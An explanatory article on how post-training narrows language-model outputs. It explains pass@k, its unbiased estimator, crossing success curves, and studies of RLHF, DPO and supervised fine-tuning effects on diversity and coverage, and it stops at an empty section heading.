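# How post-training narrows a language model's samples: output diversity, pass@k and correlated retries

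## Pass@k, diversity and why two success curves can cross

A large language model writes by drawing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Someone with a hard problem can therefore draw many answers and keep one that works. Post-training, the work that developers do on a model after its first training on raw text, usually raises the chance that a single answer is right. It often also makes the answers more alike, and in some experiments the model from before post-training solves more problems than the post-trained model when each gets hundreds of attempts. How much this matters to someone retrying after a failure depends on a metric called pass@k and on what "diversity" means.

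### From a base model to a tuned model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The resulting *base model* continues text more readily than it answers questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares a base model with a post-trained one on an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base gave George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which was post-trained from the same base model, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped.

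Lambert sorts post-training into three methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce good example answers token by token, and mostly teaches it the format of question and answer. Preference tuning uses comparisons in which people or another model pick the better of two answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those choices, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and directly shifts probability from rejected answers to preferred ones.

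The remaining method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), suits problems whose answers a program can check. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, named it and ran it as a final stage, after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, define it formally. A verifier returns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training maximizes the expected reward over the training prompts. The usual algorithm is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, it samples a group of complete answers, or *rollouts*, compares each rollout's reward with the group's average, and makes above-average rollouts more probable and below-average ones less probable.

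RLVR does not always start from a base model. In the experiments that Yue and colleagues analyzed, the mathematics runs did, but the code and image runs started from models already trained to follow instructions or to imitate a stronger model. The right comparison for those runs is with the *starting model*. The *tuned model* is always the model that the training step under study produces.

Sampling temperature also affects variety, and changing it requires no training. It rescales the model's token probabilities before each draw. The lower the temperature, the more the draws concentrate on the most likely tokens.

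### Success on one problem and on many

Let θ be the probability that one sample from a given model solves a given problem. One sample fails with probability 1 − θ, and k independent samples all fail with probability (1 − θ)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore 1 − (1 − θ)^k, and pass@k is the average of this quantity over a set of problems:

pass@k = average over problems of [1 − (1 − θ)^k]

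At k = 1, pass@k is the average of θ, which is ordinary accuracy. *Coverage*, a closely related term, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once within a stated number of samples.

The metric became standard through *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which tested OpenAI's Codex model on 164 hand-written programming problems and counted a sample as correct if it passed the problem's unit tests. Three problems shown in the paper had success rates θ of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With ten samples each, the formula gives success probabilities of practically 1, 0.84 and 0.05. Ninety more samples would leave the easiest problem's probability practically unchanged but raise the hardest one's to 0.39. At large k, changes in pass@k therefore depend almost entirely on the problems with θ near zero, which is why Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues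 (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, allocate most of their samples to such problems.

Chen and colleagues found that a Codex model with 679 million parameters had its best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and its best pass@100 at 0.8. The higher temperature makes each attempt somewhat less accurate, but the attempts vary more, so at least one of a hundred is more likely to succeed. Comparing two models at the same temperature may therefore favor one at small k and the other at large k.

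The formula assumes that every attempt is a fresh draw with the same θ. Kazdan and colleagues point out that this excludes systems that reflect on a failed answer or repair code after seeing an error message. Here, a *retry* is a new sample on the same prompt, generated without access to the failed one. Fresh draws on one problem are independent, but across a mixed set of problems, a failure makes success on the next attempt at the same problem less likely, because it suggests that the problem has a low θ.

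### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of samples

Nobody observes θ. An experimenter draws n samples on a problem, counts c correct ones, and has to estimate from those. Chen and colleagues use

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. Take n = 10, c = 2 and k = 3. Ten samples contain C(10, 3) = 120 different triples. Eight of the samples are wrong, so C(8, 3) = 56 triples contain no correct answer. The estimate is 1 − 56/120 = 0.533.

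The estimator is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over repeated experiments. Any particular set of k samples fails entirely with probability (1 − θ)^k. The ratio of binomial coefficients is the fraction of such sets that failed entirely. This fraction is an average over the sets, so its expected value is also (1 − θ)^k, even though the sets overlap.

Putting the observed rate c/n into the formula in place of the true success rate underestimates pass@k on average. Here, c/n = 0.2 gives 1 − 0.8^3 = 0.488. Chen and colleagues attribute the underestimate to drawing k samples *with* replacement from the pool of n, so that the same failed sample can count twice. They found that some of the bias remains even when n is more than five times k.

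The better formula needs n to be at least k, so pass@1000 takes at least a thousand samples on every problem. When k equals n, it can return only 0 or 1 for each problem. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) warn in *Don't Pass@k* that the variance is high as k approaches n and that model rankings become unstable, especially on small benchmarks. Much RLVR work uses AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year, so one problem changes the score by over three percentage points.

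### Four things called diversity

Papers on post-training report losses of "diversity", but they often use the word for different things. Samples can vary in their wording, their solution path (the method or line of reasoning), or their final answer. A model can also be broad or narrow in the set of problems it can solve at all, which depends on its success rates over many problems and cannot be determined from the samples for any single one.

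In an appendix, Chen and colleagues print eight Codex samples for a function that tests whether a number is prime. The samples show that wording and method can vary while the result stays the same. Three are correct. One of those tries every smaller number as a divisor, another tries only odd numbers up to the square root, and the third skips multiples of 2 and 3 with a more elaborate loop. Among the wrong samples, three consist of the same four lines of code, which classify 1 as prime. Another wraps the test in a helper function, adds comments and stops at the square root, but it also classifies 1 as prime.

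Suppose a model answers an arithmetic question with 12 in half of its samples and with 9 or 15 in the rest, and that after tuning it always answers 12. If 12 is correct, the training has done what it was meant to do: θ has risen from 0.5 to 1, and the model can still solve every problem it could before. If 9 is correct, the model can no longer solve this problem, however many ways it phrases its wrong answer. A measure of answer variety falls by the same amount in both cases. Any claim of *narrowing*, the loss of variety among samples or of coverage after post-training, should therefore specify which variety is meant, since a fall in one kind is weak evidence about the others.

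### Two curves that cross

The numbers in the following example are invented. There are 100 problems. The base model has θ = 0.2 on 90 of them and θ = 0 on the other 10. The tuned model has θ = 0.9 on 60 problems and θ = 0 on 40. Their curves are

base: pass@k = 0.9 × (1 − 0.8^k)

tuned: pass@k = 0.6 × (1 − 0.1^k)

| k | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.324 | 0.594 |
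| 3 | 0.439 | 0.599 |
| 4 | 0.531 | 0.600 |
| 5 | 0.605 | 0.600 |
| 10 | 0.803 | 0.600 |
| no limit | 0.900 | 0.600 |

On a single attempt the tuned model is three times as good. By the second attempt it has nearly exhausted what it can do, while the base model keeps picking up problems, and the curves cross between four and five samples. (Setting the base curve equal to 0.6 gives 0.8^k = 1/3, or k ≈ 4.9.)

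The tuned model's pass@5 is low because its success is unevenly distributed across problems. If it had the same average of 0.54 on each of the 100 problems, its pass@5 would be 1 − 0.46^5, or 0.98, instead of the 0.60 in the table. In general, 1 − (1 − θ)^k is a concave function of θ for k of 2 or more, meaning that each further increase in θ adds less than the one before. By Jensen's inequality, a spread in θ around a fixed average can then only lower pass@k. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, shows how much a small change in θ can matter when k is large. A problem with θ = 0.01 yields at least one success in 256 attempts with probability 0.92. If θ falls to 0.0001, that probability drops to 0.025, while pass@1 on that problem drops by less than one percentage point.

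Nothing in ordinary RLVR specifically discourages this exchange. The expected reward on a problem is θ, so the objective is pass@1 averaged over the training problems. Because the objective is linear in θ, a gain of 0.1 on a problem that the model already solves half the time counts as much as a gain of 0.1 on one that it never solves, and the objective falls only slightly when a rare success becomes rarer. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) interpret the crossing curves that Yue and colleagues measured as a sign that training makes success nearly certain on some problems and less likely on others.

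The arithmetic behind a crossing does not depend on reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) followed a robot-control model through purely supervised training, with 32 attempts from each of 500 starting conditions. Late in training, more conditions had zero successes and more had high success counts. We can infer from a crossing how success has shifted among problems, but a crossing alone is not enough to identify the cause.

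The invented limits of 0.9 and 0.6 assume that θ is exactly zero on some problems, which no finite experiment can establish. If the tuned model really had θ = 0.0001 on its 40 lost problems, its pass@256 would be 0.61, hardly different from the value in the table, yet it would overtake the base model again at roughly 13,900 samples. Coverage therefore means little unless it is reported with the sample budget.

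The gap between two curves is also a net figure. In the example, the base model could be 30 problems ahead because the tuned model lost 30 and gained none, or because it lost 40 and gained 10. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a real case on 377 programming-contest problems with 1,024 samples each. The base model solved 238 and a model tuned on mathematics and code solved 228. The gap of 10 is the difference between the 22 problems that only the base model solved and the 12 that only the tuned model solved.

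A crossing can also be noise. At k = 5, for example, the invented curves differ by half a problem in a hundred. Yang asks for statistical support for both the early gain and the later loss, and finds that many visible crossings lack it. A cap on answer length can also create or hide a crossing, because it cuts off the two models' answers at different rates.

### Who picks the right answer

Pass@k gives credit for a correct sample even if no one could have identified it. Chen and colleagues describe the metric as letting an oracle that already knows the unit tests pick the best sample. With 100 samples per problem, a further fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of the problems when the researchers used the unit tests to select a sample, and 44.5% when they selected the one with the highest average token probability.

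The gap between coverage and the accuracy of the selected answer can grow with the number of samples. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 samples per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on competition-style mathematics questions. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, while the best result from taking the most common answer or letting a reward model choose rose from 40.50% to 41.41%. In the invented example, someone who draws five answers from the base model and picks one blindly is right 18% of the time, the same as with one answer, and would do far better with the tuned model at any k. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on an alternative training objective, also ties the base model's lead to a high sampling budget and a perfect verifier.

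Few verifiers are perfect, though proof checkers for formal mathematics come close. Unit tests are less dependable. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software repairs, had tests that sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same code. They also found that the tests for 35 of 122 programming-contest problems rejected solutions listed as correct. Accepting wrong answers does the most harm when θ is small. If a checker passes every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about two thirds of the answers it passes on a problem with θ = 0.005 will be wrong, and drawing more samples will not change that proportion.

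Researchers usually score mathematics questions by checking the final answer against a key. A user with a new problem has no key, and a faulty derivation can reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore use pass@k to probe which problems are within a model's reach, and say that they do not use it to assess practical utility.

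## Preference tuning: less varied text from the same prompt

Developers use preference tuning mostly for tasks without an answer key, such as summarizing a post or writing a story, so the evidence that it narrows a model's output comes largely from comparing texts rather than counting solved problems. The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists low entropy, meaning that a model puts most of its probability on a few outputs, among the limitations of RLHF models. A released chat model has usually gone through several training steps, so it is hard to tell which one is responsible.

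### Sixteen summaries of the same post

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, separated the steps of post-training. They fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries, trained a reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons between two summaries, and then ran RLHF starting from the supervised model. In a third condition, best-of-16, they drew 16 summaries from the supervised model without further training and kept the one with the highest reward. Best-of-16 uses the reward model but no reinforcement learning, so it helps show which of the two causes a change.

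To measure variety, they drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts at temperature 1 and scored each set in three ways. The first score counts distinct word sequences, with a correction for length. The second uses Sentence-BERT to turn each summary into a vector and subtracts the average similarity between vectors from one, so it is high when the summaries differ in meaning. The third uses a language-inference model to check whether sentences from different summaries imply or contradict each other, and contradictions raise the score. They also computed all three scores across prompts, using sets with one summary from each post. A low score across prompts would mean that the model writes similar summaries whatever the post is about.

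With LLaMA, the RLHF model scored far below the supervised model on the first two measures within a prompt. The inference-based score showed no meaningful difference. The exact figures that Kirk and colleagues print are for OPT, an older family of Meta models, which they trained in five sizes. These are the smallest and the largest:

| Measure | 125M, supervised | 125M, RLHF | 6.7B, supervised | 6.7B, RLHF |
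|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt: distinct word sequences | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Same prompt: difference in meaning | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.06 |
| Same prompt: inference-based | 0.26 | −1.08 | 0.06 | −1.54 |
| Across prompts: distinct word sequences | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Across prompts: difference in meaning | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Across prompts: inference-based | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

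At 6.7 billion parameters, the two models' summaries are equally varied across posts, but the RLHF model produces nearly the same summary each time it is given the same post. The within-prompt rows are therefore the relevant ones for retries, which sample the same prompt again. The OPT models also lose variety on the inference-based score, but LLaMA did not, so this result depends on the model family.

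LLaMA's across-prompt scores fell a little after RLHF. Best-of-16 scored at least as high as the supervised model on the first two, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model alone cannot explain the drop.

The RLHF model's summaries were less varied but better. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model beat the supervised model both on Reddit posts and on news articles, which it had not been trained on.

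The study's strong finding is about short summaries, and its evidence on chat is weaker. Kirk and colleagues ran initial diversity tests on instruction-following models from the AlpacaFarm project and saw no meaningful differences. They suspect their measures missed differences because they suit outputs of about a sentence. They also note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which distorts most diversity scores.

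### How a mild preference becomes a near-certainty

The standard RLHF objective already contains a reason to expect narrowing. For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model in training produces the complete answer y, let π_ref(y) be the starting model's probability, and let r(y) be the reward. RLHF maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and grows as they differ more. β sets how heavily the objective penalizes the difference.

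The best possible policy has a closed form. Define

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the optimum. DPO trains toward a policy of the same form.

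Now take a prompt with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose that a share p of raters prefers A. Reward models usually assume the Bradley–Terry rule, under which the difference in reward between A and B equals log(p/(1 − p)). The optimum then satisfies

odds of A after tuning = odds of A before tuning × (p/(1 − p))^(1/β)

If the starting model produces A and B equally often, 60% of raters prefer A, and β is 0.1, the tuned model's odds of producing A are 1.5^10, or about 57.7 to 1, so it produces A 98.3% of the time. Collecting more comparisons would not change this, because the calculation already uses the exact 60/40 split.

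*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) proves the same result in slightly different notation. The optimal probability of an answer y is proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β), where p is the share of raters who prefer y. In the example, the two answers' probabilities are in the ratio 0.6^10 to 0.4^10, so the preferred answer again gets 98.3%. For an 80/20 preference and the same β, the paper gives 99.9999%. It puts the usual range of β at 0.01 to 0.1, and Kirk and colleagues used 0.05.

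The effect depends strongly on both β and the size of the preference. The following shares assume a starting model that is evenly split:

| β | Share of A if 60% prefer it | Share of A if 51% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 98.3% | 60% |
| 0.05 | 99.97% | 69% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 98% |

Slocum and colleagues argue that even when two synonyms are liked about equally, the optimal policy would pick one of them nearly every time. For a preference as weak as 51/49, this is true only at the bottom of their range for β. At exactly 50/50, the multiplier is 1, so tuning leaves the starting model's odds between the two words unchanged.

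The starting probabilities matter too. If the starting model produced A only 1% of the time, the multiplier of 57.7 would raise its share to 37%, making the mix of the two answers more even. Narrowing is strongest when raters like what the model already tends to produce, and some evidence suggests that they do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite work by Zhang and colleagues in which annotators favored answers that base models found more likely, even among answers matched on correctness. If the reward includes this preference as a term λ log π_ref(y), the formula for π\* raises the starting probabilities to the power 1 + λ/β. When λ equals β, the power is 2, and a 60/40 split in the starting model becomes 69/31 before any other difference in quality has an effect.

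Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA with several values of β and found that larger penalties gave *less* varied summaries, and generally worse ones. The drop in variety fits this theory badly, because a larger β should keep the tuned model closer to the supervised model, which was more varied. They offer no theoretical explanation. The formula describes the best policy under the objective, but PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm they used, may stop at a different policy. The optimum explains why preference tuning can narrow a model, but it doesn't reliably predict how much a particular training run will narrow it.

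### Preference objectives that keep more variety

The KL penalty does two jobs, which Slocum and colleagues separate. One part of it rewards entropy, that is, spreading probability over many answers. The other, the cross-entropy, penalizes answers that were unlikely under the starting model. Standard training gives both parts the same weight β. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives the entropy its own weight α, and the two-answer optimum becomes proportional to

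π_ref(y)^(β/α) · p^(1/α)

If the starting model is evenly split between two answers, 60% of raters prefer one of them, and β = 0.1, then setting α = 0.2 gives the favored answer a probability of 88% instead of 98.3%. Setting α = 1 gives it 60%, matching the share of raters who prefer it.

The new optimum is the ordinary one raised to the power β/α and rescaled, so α/β works like a temperature on complete answers. The usual sampling temperature acts on one token at a time, and a few bad tokens can ruin the rest of a text. In one example, Slocum and colleagues asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. Both stories from the DPO model were about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. At a sampling temperature of 1.4, a sister replaced the father in one story and a sibling replaced him in the other. The first story's doctor became a Dr. Amari, but the second story was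 again about a Dr. Amelia and turned into non-words. The model trained with Soft Preference Learning wrote readable stories about a Dr. Alanna with her mother and a Dr. Emma Hughes with her sister.

They expect the same concentration to hurt problem solving. In their example, 60% of the preferred solutions to a geometry problem use synthetic methods (reasoning directly from the figure) and 40% use coordinates, but only coordinates lead to the answer. If a starting model tries the two methods equally often and every attempt with coordinates succeeds, its θ is 0.5, and ten samples almost always include a correct one. Tuning to the optimum for β = 0.1 lowers θ to 0.017, and the probability that ten samples include a correct one falls to 0.16. If the synthetic method had been correct instead, the same tuning would have raised θ to 0.983.

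To test this, Slocum and colleagues trained a supervised version of Mistral 7B on a general preference dataset, once with DPO and once with Soft Preference Learning. They then drew 128 answers to each of 200 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 200 competition problems from MATH. They report best-of-N accuracy, which here seems to be the same as pass@k.

Standard DPO, sampled at the normal temperature, did best on easy and medium problems. On hard problems, it led with few samples but fell behind both Soft Preference Learning and higher-temperature DPO with more samples. At 128 samples on the hard GSM8K problems, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and higher-temperature DPO by 4%. Soft Preference Learning needed 84 samples to match standard DPO's result with 128.

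The curves cross again here, and both belong to preference-tuned models. Within the same budget, a more varied tuned model could solve hard problems that DPO left unsolved. The reported gains are relative to DPO, so they don't show that DPO made the supervised model worse at those problems. The hard group is only part of a set of 200 problems, so a 10% lead amounts to fewer than 20 problems.

*Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another modified objective and tests it on summaries and general instructions. Compared with ordinary RLHF, this objective raised output diversity by 16.66% on Gemma-2B and 6.22% on Gemma-7B, and by 18.30% and 14.41% on two small Llama models, with a favorable balance between diversity and quality. On some measures of wording, the outputs were even more varied than the supervised model's. Preference tuning evidently does not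 have to reduce variety as much as the standard recipe does, at least in wording.

### Counting only outputs of adequate quality

If a base model produces 32 different programs and all of them are broken, their variety isn't useful. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li et al., 2025) therefore measures variety only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. By that measure, preference-tuned models are often more varied than base models.

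The researchers wrote 108 open-ended programming prompts, each of which describes an input format and lets the model decide what the function does with the input. Each model wrote 32 programs per prompt. A program is valid if it runs on every test input without an error and returns something. Two valid programs count as the same if they return the same output for every test input. The simplest version of the measure, *effective semantic diversity*, is the number of different valid programs divided by 32.

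This can reverse a comparison. Suppose a supervised model and a tuned model each write 32 programs. If the supervised model writes 8 valid programs, all different, it scores 8/32, or 0.25. If the tuned model writes 24 valid programs that fall into 12 kinds, it scores 12/32, or 0.375, even though half of its valid programs are duplicates. Similarly, Shypula and colleagues found that preference-tuned models generally repeated themselves more than supervised ones among valid programs, but wrote so many more valid programs that their overall score was higher.

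The advantage was larger for reinforcement learning than for DPO. Among models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, reinforcement learning raised effective diversity on the programming prompts by a Cohen's d of 2.49 over supervised fine-tuning. Cohen's d is the difference between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.8 counts as large. DPO's effect was 0.39, which was not significantly different from zero. The reinforcement learning group is also mixed, because it includes Tülu 3 models, whose last training stage used verifiable rewards. The comparison therefore provides little evidence that DPO by itself increases useful variety in code. Both the reinforcement learning and DPO models wrote programs that were less varied in syntax and wording.

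For creative writing, Shypula and colleagues used 100 story prompts and had GPT-4.1-mini rate the quality of each story and the overlap in theme between pairs. Effective diversity, which multiplies thematic variety by the quality of both stories, rose by 0.96 with DPO and by 2.76 with reinforcement learning. The stories also used more varied wording. But the judge's rating of thematic variety alone fell by 1.61 with DPO and by 4.67 with reinforcement learning. Effective diversity still rose because the gain in quality outweighed this fall.

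These results are compatible with those of Kirk and colleagues: in both, preference-tuned models can produce better outputs that resemble each other more. Whether this is a loss depends on what the user does with the outputs. Someone collecting different working programs may prefer the tuned model. Pass@k also ignores bad outputs, but a second correct answer among the k samples doesn't raise the score, and a program can do something valid on an open-ended prompt without solving any particular problem.

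### The variety of the training data

Supervised fine-tuning also changes how varied a model's text is. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* finds that the supervised and reward-based stages affect the spread of next-token predictions differently from the spread of complete outputs. Skobelev and colleagues cite work in which variety fell most during supervised fine-tuning for some model families and during DPO for others.

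The paper's own experiments test supervised fine-tuning. They measure variety by collision, the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt coincide, or more generally by the average similarity of the two answers. The reported ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the people it should imitate. A ratio of 2 means that the model has half as many effective choices as the human data, and a ratio below 1 means that it is more varied than the human data. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four starting models, all already instruction-tuned, had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On a collection of human solutions to programming tasks, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were less varied than human programmers and others more. Fine-tuning on the human answers moved ratios both above and below 1 closer to 1.

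This is expected from the supervised objective, which is lowest when the model reproduces the distribution of its training data. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability between the model and the data cannot exceed the square root of the KL divergence from the data distribution to the model. With enough data and a good fit, variety therefore approaches the level in the data. Preference tuning has a different optimum, π\*, so a better fit to the raters' preferences does not restore the raters' own variety.

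The source of the data can then matter more than the training method. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B in one domain and tested them in another, such as Reddit posts followed by news articles. One of their remedies for the drop in quality is pseudo-labeling, in which a larger teacher model answers prompts from the new domain and the smaller model is trained to prefer these answers to the existing ones.

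Llama's news summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on Reddit data and 83% of the time after supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers, as judged by a language model. Karouzos and colleagues also report that this pseudo-labeling induced mode collapse, their term for a severe loss of variety. A single teacher's answers are probably less varied than text from many human writers, which would explain why supervised training can restore variety in one study and contribute to its loss in another.

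### From varied text to solved problems

Less varied text does not by itself show lower coverage. For a problem with a correct answer, the formula for π\* gives the exact condition under which tuning to the optimum lowers θ:

odds of a correct answer after tuning = odds before × (average of exp(r/β) over correct answers) / (average of exp(r/β) over wrong answers)

Both averages are over answers drawn from the starting model. The success rate falls only if the second average is larger, meaning the reward model on balance gives higher scores to wrong answers to that problem. For example, if θ is 0.05 before tuning, β is 0.1, and raters prefer correct answers to wrong ones by 60 to 40, θ rises to 0.75. If raters prefer the wrong answers by the same margin, perhaps because those sound more confident or are better laid out, θ falls to 0.0009, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts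 drops from 0.994 to 0.087. A diversity score computed from the texts alone does not show which of these two cases occurred.

Supervised fine-tuning provides measured cases in which variety and coverage moved in opposite directions. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compares three checkpoints from supervised training on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Adding the reported gap between pass@K and pass@1 to pass@1 gives the last column:

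| Checkpoint | Token entropy | Pass@1 | Pass@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least training | 0.281 | 9.7 | 23.4 |
| Moderate training | 0.184 | 15.2 | 30.5 |
| Most training | 0.024 | 15.8 | 27.0 |

Between the first two checkpoints, entropy fell by a third while pass@K rose by seven points. With further training, both fell. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) similarly reports that supervised fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B reduced the diversity of its answers but raised its pass@k above the base model's.

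The direct test for preference tuning would measure pass@k for the same model before and after tuning, on the same problems and over a range of temperatures. Kirk and colleagues judged summaries by preference, and Shypula and colleagues used prompts without a correct answer, so neither study can provide this measurement. Slocum and colleagues did score repeated attempts at mathematics, but their comparison with DPO shows which preference objective does better on hard problems, not whether either one produces a model that solves fewer of them than the supervised model it started from.

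## Fine-tuning on school mathematics: success rates move towards zero and one

In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) repeatedly measured pass@k on the same problems as two small models went through ten rounds of supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Accuracy kept rising, but pass@k for larger k started to fall because the models became nearly certain to succeed on some problems and to fail on others.

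### Accuracy rises after pass@k has peaked

Dang and colleagues trained Google's Gemma-2-2B and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-0.5B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a collection of rephrased GSM8K and MATH questions with worked answers. They then trained them with GRPO on another 30,000 rephrased questions. They tested checkpoints on GSM8K and MATH-500 by sampling 100 answers per problem, normally at a temperature of 0.8.

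The pass@k estimates come from putting the share of correct answers, θ, directly into 1 − (1 − θ)^k, which underestimates pass@k on average. With 100 samples and k = 32, the error reaches about six percentage points for a problem with θ near 0.03 and shrinks to zero as θ approaches zero or one. The error therefore probably reduces the earlier checkpoints' measured lead and is unlikely to have created it.

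Pass@1 kept improving as fine-tuning went on, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked much earlier. An appendix suggests how large the later fall was. With the temperature tuned, the best pass@8 of any Qwen checkpoint was 0.760, and the last checkpoint's was 0.737. (The main text prints matching best values for smaller k under Gemma's name, so one of the labels must be wrong.)

Reinforcement learning from these checkpoints raised pass@1 further, but pass@k for larger k could still fall. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (2025), an earlier workshop version, makes the stronger claim in its abstract that pass@k "fails to recover".

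All of these comparisons are between checkpoints that had already trained for at least one epoch, so they don't show that the last checkpoint solves fewer problems than the base model. The fall also doesn't always happen. Dang and colleagues trained a larger starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for five epochs on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of mathematics, science and coding questions with answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, pass@16 and pass@32 grew more slowly after a while but did not drop.

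### From one favorite answer to two peaks

To see how the samples had changed, Dang and colleagues measured three kinds of diversity in Gemma's 100 answers to each GSM8K problem. Answer diversity is the number of different final answers divided by the number of samples. Operation diversity is the same ratio for sequences of arithmetic steps, so two different calculations that reach the same answer count separately. They measured semantic diversity by comparing text embeddings of the complete solutions.

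All three measures fell steadily as fine-tuning continued. The model was converging on one solution path for each problem, as well as one answer.

This is connected to pass@k through the error rate on each problem, 1 − θ. With more training, the average error rate on the GSM8K test problems fell, but the histogram of error rates split into two peaks, one near 0 and one near 1. One would expect this if the model increasingly repeats a single answer to each problem, right on some problems and wrong on others.

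Dang and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a much simpler model, a linear classifier with 1,000 input features and two overlapping classes. With so many features, it can separate its training examples perfectly. It then keeps reducing its loss by scaling up its weights, which pushes its predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1, even for test points it misclassifies. Its pass@1 improves while its pass@k drops. The researchers suspect that language models become overconfident in a similar way, but the classifier is only an analogy, because it has two possible answers and no intermediate steps.

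If supervised training fits the data distribution well, the model's samples should be nearly as varied as the data, but ten passes over 30,000 examples may overfit instead. The result also depends on the data. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target, so a program can list every valid solution. After fine-tuning on several solutions per problem, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct found on average 71% of a test problem's valid solutions, with a pass@1 of 0.333. A version of the same model trained with GRPO had a higher pass@1 of 0.429 but found only 27% of the solutions.

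### How the spread in success rates limits pass@k

Let e = 1 − θ be the error rate on one problem. Expected pass@k over the test problems is 1 − E[e^k]. For k of 2 or more, e^k can be written as (e²)^(k/2), and raising a number to the power k/2 is a convex function. Jensen's inequality then gives

E[e^k] ≥ (E[e²])^(k/2)

The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, and e has the same variance as θ. Therefore

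expected pass@k ≤ 1 − ((mean error)² + Var(θ))^(k/2)

Dang and colleagues call the mean error the bias, so this is a bias–variance tradeoff for pass@k. An increase in either bias or variance lowers the upper bound on pass@k.

At k = 2, the two sides are equal. If fine-tuning raises accuracy from 0.50 to 0.55 but also raises the variance of θ from 0.10 to 0.17, pass@2 falls from 0.65 to about 0.63.

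Variance hurts because a second attempt helps only if the first one fails and the second succeeds, which has probability θ(1 − θ) on a given problem. This is zero when θ is 0 or 1 and largest when θ is 0.5. Averaged over problems, the gain from a second attempt is

pass@2 − pass@1 = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) − Var(θ)

Variance in success rates across problems reduces the average gain from a retry by an equal amount. In the example, the gain falls from 15 percentage points to just under 8. This variance also means that two attempts at the same problem tend to succeed or fail together.

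For larger k, the formula gives only an upper bound, often a loose one. The last Qwen checkpoint had a pass@2 of 0.547, which limits its pass@4 to at most 0.795 and its pass@8 to at most 0.958. The reported values were 0.648 and 0.737. Dang and colleagues write that the increase in variance "directly explains the drop", but this is strictly true only at k = 2. At k = 32, the result depends mostly on how many problems have θ close to zero, and the histogram's peak at an error rate of 1 is better evidence of that than the variance is.

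### Equally good options under reinforcement learning

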